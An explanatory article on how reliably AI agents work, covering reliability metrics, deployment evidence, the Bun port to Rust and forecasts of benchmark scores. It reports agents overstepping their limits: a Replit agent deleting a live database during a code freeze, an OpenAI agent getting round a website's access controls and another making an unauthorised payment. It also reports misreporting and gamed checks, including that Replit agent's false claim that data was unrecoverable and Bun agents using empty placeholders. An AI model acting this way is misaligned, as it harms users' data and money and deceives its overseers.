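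Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed. On tau-bench, calibration was 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination also improved, from 0.41 to 0.57 to 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But on GAIA, discrimination has stalled or worsened in some recent models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent there, scored 0.57, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73. A company deciding which of Gemini's answers a person should check would get little help from the model's stated confidence.

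Safety improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one of the rules in 64% of its tau-bench trials, and GPT-5.5 did in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. The harm score improved only from 0.30 to 0.40, so the remaining violations are not much milder than before. But GPT-5.5 had only about five trials with a violation, far too few to estimate how bad its worst failures might be.

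### What the faulty tasks had hidden

The researchers also compared the 26 sound tasks with all 50 original airline tasks. The figures for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting come from the pages *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The figures for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, come from Princeton University's *Agent* page for that model. All these figures predate the corrected consistency formula.

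| | GPT-5.2, all 50 | GPT-5.2, sound 26 | o1, all 50 | o1, sound 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% | 49.6% | 72.3% |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Predictability | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Safety | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Predictability rose most because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it does a task correctly and says so. Across all the agents, consistency did not reliably improve. An impossible task can even raise outcome consistency, since every agent fails it every time.

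The Princeton team also found faults in GAIA. Agents could reach the answers in three ways: the correct answer was in a file they could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and websites hosted copies of the answers. The team closed off all three and fixed faults that had lowered agents' scores, including one that made them fail every task with an Excel file. These changes push scores in opposite directions, so older GAIA results aren't a safe baseline for measuring progress.

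### Is reliability separate from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues respond in an appendix to the objection that reliability need not be measured separately because a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent. But they reply that current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic benchmarks, and will probably stay far from it because researchers keep making harder ones.

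The reply works for benchmarks, but less well for jobs. A shop's refund requests don't become harder each time a better model comes out, so an agent's accuracy on a fixed job could approach 100%, leaving less room for inconsistency. An agent that averages 60% can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.04 to 1, depending on how its failures are spread. At 90%, the lowest possible value is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. Greater capability therefore makes this metric redundant only gradually, as accuracy nears 100%. It doesn't make measuring severity redundant, because an agent that fails once in a hundred attempts might still delete a database on that attempt.

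A more basic difficulty is the meaning of "reliability". Under the engineering definition in the first section, an agent that always fails is completely unreliable, and single-trial success on a representative set of requests measures reliability. Rabanser and colleagues respond that this definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known mix of requests and fixed operating conditions, and that agents in general have none of these. They offer their metrics as a working substitute until the field agrees on all three. This is reasonable for a general-purpose agent on the open web, but a shop needs the substitute less because it can say fairly well what its customers ask for and what counts as a failure.

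The other objection in the appendix is that reliability, as the study measures it, isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. An agent that can reach a solution by several routes may also cope better when one is blocked. The researchers answer that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. In their example of an agent that handles orders, the sequence of actions matters. If the agent sometimes charges the card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps could leave a customer charged for an item that isn't available.

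That answer helps a deployer choose an agent, but the finding that reliability lags accuracy depends on one set of weights. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, points out that a bank and a research assistant would need very different weights, and that the paper gives no guidance on choosing them. The reviewer also asks whether some of the metrics measure the same thing, in which case the average would count it twice.

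### How much of the lag comes from the design

On tau-bench, Claude 3 Haiku's overall reliability is 0.70 and GPT-5.5's is 0.89. More than four-fifths of the difference comes from predictability. Consistency rose by only 0.10, and robustness didn't rise, because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98. Its robustness score was that high because its accuracy, which was 20.5%, barely fell when conditions changed.

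So an agent that fails four times out of five still scores high on two of the three components, which leaves a better agent little room to score higher. This was partly deliberate. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, their post about the preprint, that they designed the metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically bring higher reliability. They also settled the list before running the experiments, so they didn't pick metrics to produce the result. But when metrics depend little on accuracy, we should expect reliability scores to rise more slowly than accuracy, even for agents that are becoming much more dependable in the ordinary sense.

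Predictability is less independent of accuracy than the paper suggests. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy, so the score can rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without the agent getting any better at judging when it will fail. Some of the measured gain in reliability therefore reflects higher accuracy, which makes reliability's lag behind accuracy look smaller. Leaving out safety has the opposite effect. If safety were a fourth equal component, the rise in reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 would be 0.24 instead of 0.18.

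Differences in temperature may also explain some of the lack of progress in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, and warn that this may overstate how reliable agents are in ordinary use. But users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, while most of the older ones ran at zero.

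The study used a single scaffold for each benchmark, which could also hold newer models back. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the same team found this on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better there in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the team's scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat the reliability tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On November 25, 2026, the dashboard still had no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 continues the trend.

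The study also leaves out what happens after a failure. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the study's four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. A wrong booking costs an airline much less if the agent notices and reverses it than if nobody finds it.

From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and reliability by 0.16, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. In their post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so they don't believe the straight-line projection from their results, which reaches 100% reliability in about three years. On that view, the two trends should be compared by how many times smaller each shortfall became. The failure rate fell from 83.3% to 20.0%, a factor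 of about four, while the reliability shortfall fell from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of about two. Reliability still improved less than accuracy on this scale, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw gains.

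## What records from deployed agents show

The Princeton study, like the benchmarks before it, tested agents on prepared tasks. Hardly any published data let readers check an agent's benchmark score against its success rate on the real requests it later handles. Companies seldom publish failure rates, and public records of agents' work rarely include a benchmark score for the same model and scaffold. The available evidence includes a survey of companies, a large collection of agent-written code changes, two productivity trials, and accounts of individual projects and accidents.

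### How well one test predicts another

An agent's score on one set of cases can overstate its score on another. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents example cases to use in developing solutions to engineering problems, then grades the solutions on hidden cases. The three strongest models would have scored about 64 on the visible cases but scored 48 on the hidden ones. One in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

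On five of the nine tasks whose visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the visible score was at most 3.1 points too high. The gap grew when the hidden cases tested something new. A benchmark is therefore likely to be a better guide to a shop's ordinary requests than to its unusual ones.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports a competition for industrial agents in which teams had both a public rank and a rank on a hidden evaluation. The two ranks correlated at 0.69 for 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams on the execution track. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that overall scores fail to predict what an operator would see in deployment. The hidden evaluation was also a test, and with only 13 teams, the true correlation on the execution track could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

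*AlphaEval* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between benchmarks and production work with 94 tasks built from companies' requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. Scores also ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. These tasks may well be closer to real work, but nobody has yet shown that the scores predict how an agent performs once a company deploys it.

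### How companies keep agents reliable

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best account of agents in commercial use. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, all collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described systems in production or pilot use. The most common top concern included reliability, which raises the question of how these systems reached production.

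Companies mostly gave their agents little freedom. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agents follow a largely fixed sequence of tasks. One agent investigates faults in computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change anything itself. Another helps clinicians get insurance approval by following a set order of checks.

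Short runs help because the chance of an error grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result, it completes ten steps correctly 82% of the time but a hundred steps only 13%. A person who checks the work every ten steps can stop an error before the agent builds on it.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark like those described above, with fixed test tasks and expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons between versions in live use. In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people checked the agent's output, and 52% used a language model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used such a judge also had people review some of the output. Some of these teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and spot-checked the rest.

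These percentages are less precise than they look because every survey question was optional. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, so the 74% represents 23 people, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The survey also reached people mainly through agent-building events and the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

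Many of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which are now more than a year old. Today's agents can work unsupervised for much longer, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date. Some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows, and this finding may last. A higher benchmark score didn't help them if the prompts and checks built around the old model no longer worked.

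The study didn't measure failure rates, but the researchers are working on a follow-up that audits deployed systems directly. A later paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), examines how developers supervise software agents. It notes that most earlier research on oversight was either theoretical or used artificial checking tasks.

### Agent-written pull requests

Software projects on GitHub provide a much larger public record. The dataset *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 pull requests made in 116,211 repositories by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

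Maintainers accept most of these changes in popular projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, and maintainers had merged 61% of them. But the rate depends heavily on which pull requests a study includes. Copilot's acceptance rate is 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and 68.0% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), although both use the AIDev dataset. The second study kept only closed pull requests from projects with certain licences that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Leaving out pull requests that are still open can raise the rate considerably.

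Comparisons between agents have a similar problem. In the task-level study, maintainers accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests and 45% of Copilot's. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, which then opens the pull request itself. Its bad attempts are therefore public too. If users of another agent read its work first and submit only what they like, its acceptance rate will be higher even if the two agents write equally good code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that the dataset doesn't record whether an agent acted on its own or a person invoked it.

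Acceptance rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Codex did best on documentation, with 92% accepted. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study that found a 46% rejection rate for bug fixes by agents.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones from the same popular repositories and found that maintainers accepted the agents' less often. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that another study found the same for Claude Code when it compared pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. That comparison is better because it rules out the explanation that agents work for less experienced people or in stricter projects. The tasks may still differ, since a developer might give an agent only routine chores, or only the jobs that nobody else wanted.

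The human group may also include code that an agent wrote. AIDev identifies agents by their accounts, labels and traces in the code's history, so it classifies an agent's work as human-written if a developer submits it without any of these signs.

Acceptance doesn't measure correctness. Researchers who examined rejected agent pull requests by hand found that the main reasons included failing builds or tests, but also abandonment by reviewers and duplication of other work, which have little to do with whether the code is correct. An owner can also merge a change without reading it closely. The 61% can't be compared with METR's maintainer study, where reviewers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the agents in that study had one attempt and nobody chose which patches to submit.

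The pull requests in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* are also getting old. They date from December 2024 to about the summer of 2025, before any current model came out.

### METR's productivity trials

Many of these problems can be avoided with a randomised trial, in which chance determines which tasks a developer may use AI for. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The leading agents had already passed more than half of SWE-bench Verified, so a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that an agent saves time. The two measure different things, though, since a benchmark counts patches that pass, while the trial counted everything the developer did to finish the job, including instructing the AI and correcting its work.

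METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

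METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

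METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended ones that were awkward to define. The 19% slowdown is best read as a result about early-2025 tools on the tasks developers were willing to submit, so it isn't evidence that agents slow developers down today.

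Asking people how much time they save is easier but gives weaker evidence. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The strongest example in favour of deployed agents is a project far too large for any benchmark in the earlier sections. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator used agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years.

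Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The project went through several stages:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each change, one agent wrote the code and two others, who saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong.
3. Agents worked through about 16,000 errors from the Rust compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules.
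4. Agents fixed failures in Bun's existing tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.
5. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running.

The tests were the main reason this could work. They are written in TypeScript, so they could check both the old and the new version. One platform had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Few companies have anything comparable for their own work, and Pan and colleagues found that most agents get no fast, automatic signal of whether they are right.

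Users also kept the old version while the agents worked, so a bad translation wasted only computing time and some of Sumner's attention. When the agents put empty placeholders in place of functions that wouldn't compile, Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions and ran the process again. Pass@k suits this kind of work because a good check can pick out the successes. The whole port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices.

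Even this test suite missed some errors. By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and Sumner's team had fixed them all. One occurred because a line that updated the development server was inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust removes it from the version that users get. Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, though more may appear as more people use it.

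Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and had an interest in the result. But Willison (2026) inspected Claude Code's files and found the Rust version of Bun inside, which suggests that it was already running on millions of devices. The port is therefore good evidence of what agents can do under expert supervision with an excellent test suite. One success can't show how often similar projects fail, especially since people are less likely to write about failures.

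### When one failure matters more than the average

Two minutes into the full translation of Bun, one of the agents ran `git reset --hard`, a command that throws away changes not yet saved in the project's history. Other agents were working in the same folder and risked losing their work. Sumner told the agents not to use such commands and restarted the process.

In July 2025, an equally careless action by an agent from Replit, a coding platform, had much worse consequences. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the running system. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by hand.

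Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for undoing changes, and building a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures limit what an error can destroy, so they help even if the agent makes as many errors as before.

An average success rate can hide the risk of a rare but expensive failure. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of requests and each failure costs $5 to fix, or 50 cents per request. A second agent fails on only 1%, but on one request in 10,000 it loses data worth $100,000. The second agent would score far better on a benchmark, yet its data losses alone would cost an average of $10 per request. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 30,000 trials without such a loss to be confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

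OpenAI's reports of misbehaving agents show that such failures can also stay hidden after they happen. By October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest additions. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, which an automated grader did not consistently flag as a problem. In another, an agent trying to complete a task made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. A grader that checked only whether the task was complete could have passed that trial.

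All four new cases happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. A company's incident log for last month may likewise omit failures that no one has noticed yet.

These cases don't give a failure rate for OpenAI's customers. The ones Forlini describes involved internal models or testing, and Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* says that six incidents disclosed in September arose during training and evaluation of unreleased models. OpenAI's list also didn't include the number of tasks its agents had completed without incident.

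METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, including 24 from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of those 24, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports, which probably reflects what Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so ordinary monitoring could have caught all of them. METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or kept private.

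### What a deployer can measure

A company can answer many of the questions that public benchmarks leave open by testing an agent on its own past work. In Pan and colleagues' study, four of the five interviewed teams that built a test set made it from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The set doesn't have to be large to give a rough success rate. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) used small samples to estimate an agent's pass rate on a full set of about 500 tasks. Estimates from 10 tasks were off by 9 to 12 points on average, and those from 100 tasks by about 3. The company should keep some cases, including unusual requests, from the developers who tune the agent, because OWE-Bench's visible scores were most misleading when the hidden cases differed from the visible ones.

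The company should run each important task several times to find out which requests to send to a person, and repeat the runs after any change to the model, prompts or tools.

Each failure also needs a record of the harm it would have caused, including any that the final result doesn't show. Testing will rarely reveal the worst failures, for the reason the 30,000 trials make clear. Where one mistake could be disastrous, removing the agent's ability to make it is more practical than relying on tests, for example by giving the agent read-only access or requiring approval before it deletes anything.

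The cost of review decides whether a fairly accurate agent saves any work. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do a task alone, *p* the agent's success rate, and *r* the time it takes to instruct the agent and check its result. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time is *r* + (1 − *p*)*T*. The agent saves time only if

*r* < *pT*

If an agent succeeds at a 30-minute task 80% of the time, it saves time only when *r*, the time needed to check its work, is below 24 minutes. An agent with the same score could save most of the time on work that is quick to check but lose time on work that takes nearly as long to check as to do. A company can find *r* by timing its own staff, but not from a public benchmark.

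Reviewers also miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that looking at outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's mistakes, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is too expensive for most deployers. A company can measure how much its reviewers miss by planting known errors in the work they check. If an agent is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 2% of all the work goes out wrong. Reviewers would have to catch 90% of the errors to cut that to 1%. *READY or Not* (2026) offers a method for choosing how to oversee an agent. The company sets a reliability target, finds the cheapest form of oversight that meets it, and checks the result on cases it didn't use to make the choice.

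## Forecasts of benchmark scores, and what a ceiling does to them

A company can test its current agent, but its plans also depend on future ones. Forecasters estimate how good those will be by extending past benchmark scores. In late 2024 and early 2025, three groups of forecasters did this for SWE-bench Verified, and each expected a best score of 85% or more within about a year. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Whether this means agents improved more slowly than expected depends on how high a score the benchmark allows. Contamination can also distort a trend by raising scores without any gain in ability, a floor can hide progress until scores jump, and a change of benchmark or setup can make later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones.

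### Straight lines and S-curves

The simplest forecast is a straight line through scores plotted against release dates. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% a year later, or about 3.5 points a month. A line through those two points reaches 100% in March 2026 and then keeps rising, although no score can exceed 100%.

An S-curve avoids this by flattening out near an upper limit *L*:

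score = *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *t* is the date, *b* sets how steep the curve is and *a* sets when it rises. The formula can be rearranged as

ln(score / (*L* − score)) = *a* + *bt*

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which rises in a straight line over time if scores follow the S-curve. With a limit of 100%, a score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2, so the step from 50% to 73% is as large in log-odds as the step from 73% to 88%. The forecaster usually has to assume a value for *L*, because scores from the lower half of the curve are very weak evidence of where it will level off.

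In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores in two steps. They first fit a straight line that predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, from its release date. They then use an S-curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. Only the S-curve needs an upper limit, because the rating has no maximum, and they set that limit at 100% for SWE-bench Verified.

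In a test on past scores of 38 models on six other benchmarks, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so this is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

### Three forecasts and their outcomes

| Forecast | Made | For | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
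| AI Digest survey (median) | winter 2024–25 | end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

The survey had 421 participants, most of them early in AI careers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best SWE-bench Verified score at the time as 55.0%, or 71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The survey counted results from any scaffold. A prediction market on the same question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, required a system to work within realistic deployment constraints and have no unfair advantage over people.

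Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts because scores depended so much on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their own simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. They predicted 54% for the simple scaffold and 87% for the best scaffolds.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% within a few months. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) counts Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the outcome and calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". Anthropic had also reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, using a method that ran several attempts at each task and selected among them. By that figure, the prediction was about 5 points too high instead of 10.5.

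All three predictions were too high, but the curve behind one of them was more accurate about timing. From that curve, Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score was 80.9% in late February and 95.5% by June, so it passed 90% within about three months of their central date.

Their forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. They expected 90% in January 2028, but by September 2026 Vals AI had measured 97.0% with its own simple scaffold. Vals AI may allow longer runs than their 50-message limit, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of at least 16 months. They had warned that models trained to reason at length might break the trend. Such models can plan, test and retry without an elaborate scaffold prompting them to.

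Forecasts for other benchmarks in the same year mostly erred the other way:

| Benchmark | Survey median, end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; expert = 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

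SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the five for which the survey median was too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that even Jonas Vollmer, who placed 10th of 413 in the survey, did worst on this question. If agents had been improving more slowly in general, the other forecasts should have been too high as well. A better explanation is something specific to SWE-bench Verified, and a ceiling on its scores is the obvious candidate.

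Epoch AI doubted this in its review of the survey. It put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%, too few to hold scores near 80%, and suggested that models still couldn't do some of the tasks or that the result was chance. It also noted that models had, between them, solved 87% of the tasks at some time. OpenAI's audit later found more flawed tasks than Epoch AI had assumed, enough to limit scores to 83.6%. The 87% figure is still evidence that this limit isn't absolute, because models must have passed some of the flawed tasks to reach it.

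### The same six points on two scales

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With a limit of 100%, the log-odds rose by 0.35:

ln(80.9 / 19.1) − ln(74.9 / 25.1) = 1.44 − 1.09 = 0.35

With a limit of 83.6%, they rose by 1.25, about three and a half times as much:

ln(80.9 / 2.7) − ln(74.9 / 8.7) = 3.40 − 2.15 = 1.25

In the first case, agents closed about a quarter of the gap that remained. In the second, they closed more than two-thirds of it.

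A comparison with the year before shows whether progress slowed. The table gives the gain in log-odds per six months for several assumed limits:

| Assumed limit | August 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| 83.6% | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 82% | 1.37 | 1.94 |

With a limit of 100%, the pace fell by about 60%. With a limit of 83.6% it barely changed, and with 82% it increased. Epoch AI's estimate of the flawed tasks implies a limit of 90% to 95%, which would still mean a clear slowdown. Whether the pace slowed therefore depends on whether about 8% or 16% of the tasks are impossible to solve fairly, and two careful reviews reached different figures.

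A low limit also makes the calculated gain more sensitive to chance variation in scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found that ten runs of the same agent on this benchmark could differ by 2 to 6 points. If the later score had been one point higher or lower, the gain would range from 0.29 to 0.42 with a limit of 100%, but from 0.92 to 1.72 with a limit of 83.6%. A curve fitted this close to its limit should have wide error bars, even if the limit is certain.

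If 83.6% is the highest score a model can fairly reach, all three forecasts were too high to be met fairly. The score of 80.9% is about 97% of that limit, so a forecast that agents would solve 88% of the *fair* tasks would have been too low. But the survey didn't ask about fair tasks, and its participants reasoned from published scores, so they did overestimate what they were asked to predict.

### When contamination pushes the other way

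Contamination alone can make scores rise. The increase from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those tasks earlier models had solved, so memorization might explain much of the increase or only a little. If memorization added three points to the later score and none to the earlier one, the log-odds gain, calculated with a ceiling of 83.6%, would shrink from 1.25 to 0.46.

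The ceiling and contamination therefore distort the trend in opposite directions, and a forecaster who corrects for only one can end up further from the truth than one who corrects for neither. Correcting only for the ceiling makes memorized fixes look like unusually rapid progress, because the correction gives each solved task a lot of weight near the maximum score.

Continuing the latest pace for another six months gives a forecast for August 2026 of 86% with a limit of 100%, or 83% with a limit of 83.6%. Both are well below the 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard on September 1. With a limit of 100%, that score is a log-odds gain of about 2.0 in six months, nearly six times the previous gain. The log-odds are undefined with a limit of 83.6%, because the score is above it.

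Forecasters therefore need to decide what they are predicting. Published scores include whatever models gain from memory and from guessing what the hidden tests require, so a limit near 100% turned out to be right for them. A forecast of how many bugs an agent can fix without such help needs a lower limit and data that exclude those gains. New tasks are the best source of such data, provided someone checks that they are fair.

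A private test set doesn't fully solve the problem. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks whose official scores come from hidden tasks. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the numbers the puzzles use for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither those colours nor the benchmark. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. A developer can generate millions of them without seeing the hidden ones. Whether this counts as contamination depends partly on the definition, but such training raises the score more than it raises the general ability the benchmark was built to measure.

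### ARC-AGI-3 and the floor

The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People could complete every game, but the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the hidden games at launch.

The scoring compares how many actions the agent and a person need for each level. An agent's score for a level is

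(person's actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap for agents that do better than people. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, and the software stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The formula leaves a lot of room for improvement that hardly shows:

| What the agent does in every game | Score |
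|---|---|
| Completes the first two levels, with five times a person's actions | 0.8% |
| Completes all five levels, with five times a person's actions | 4% |
| Completes all five levels, with twice a person's actions | 25% |
| Completes all five levels, with a person's number of actions | 100% |

An agent that had learned to finish two levels of every game would still have scored under 1%, and one that could finish every game, but slowly, might have scored 4%.

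Scores soon jumped. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. Nobody could have fitted a useful curve to the launch scores. On the log-odds scale, the 0.4-point gap between the worst and best models at launch is larger than the 32.5-point gain between July and September.

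The floor probably came mostly from the games themselves, where understanding half the rules earns little credit, so the squared penalty may not be the main reason for the jump. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. In one setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected agents to solve games long before they could solve them efficiently. Counting completed levels would have shown some earlier progress, but perhaps not much.

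Official scores at launch also did not reflect some of what models could do, so a forecaster who used only those scores would have missed it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game under official conditions, but 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers had designed with knowledge of some of the games. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways, so a forecaster who relied only on the 97.1% would have expected too much on unfamiliar games.

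### Changes of setup and benchmark

A score can also jump because someone changed the test setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarised old material when the record grew too long.

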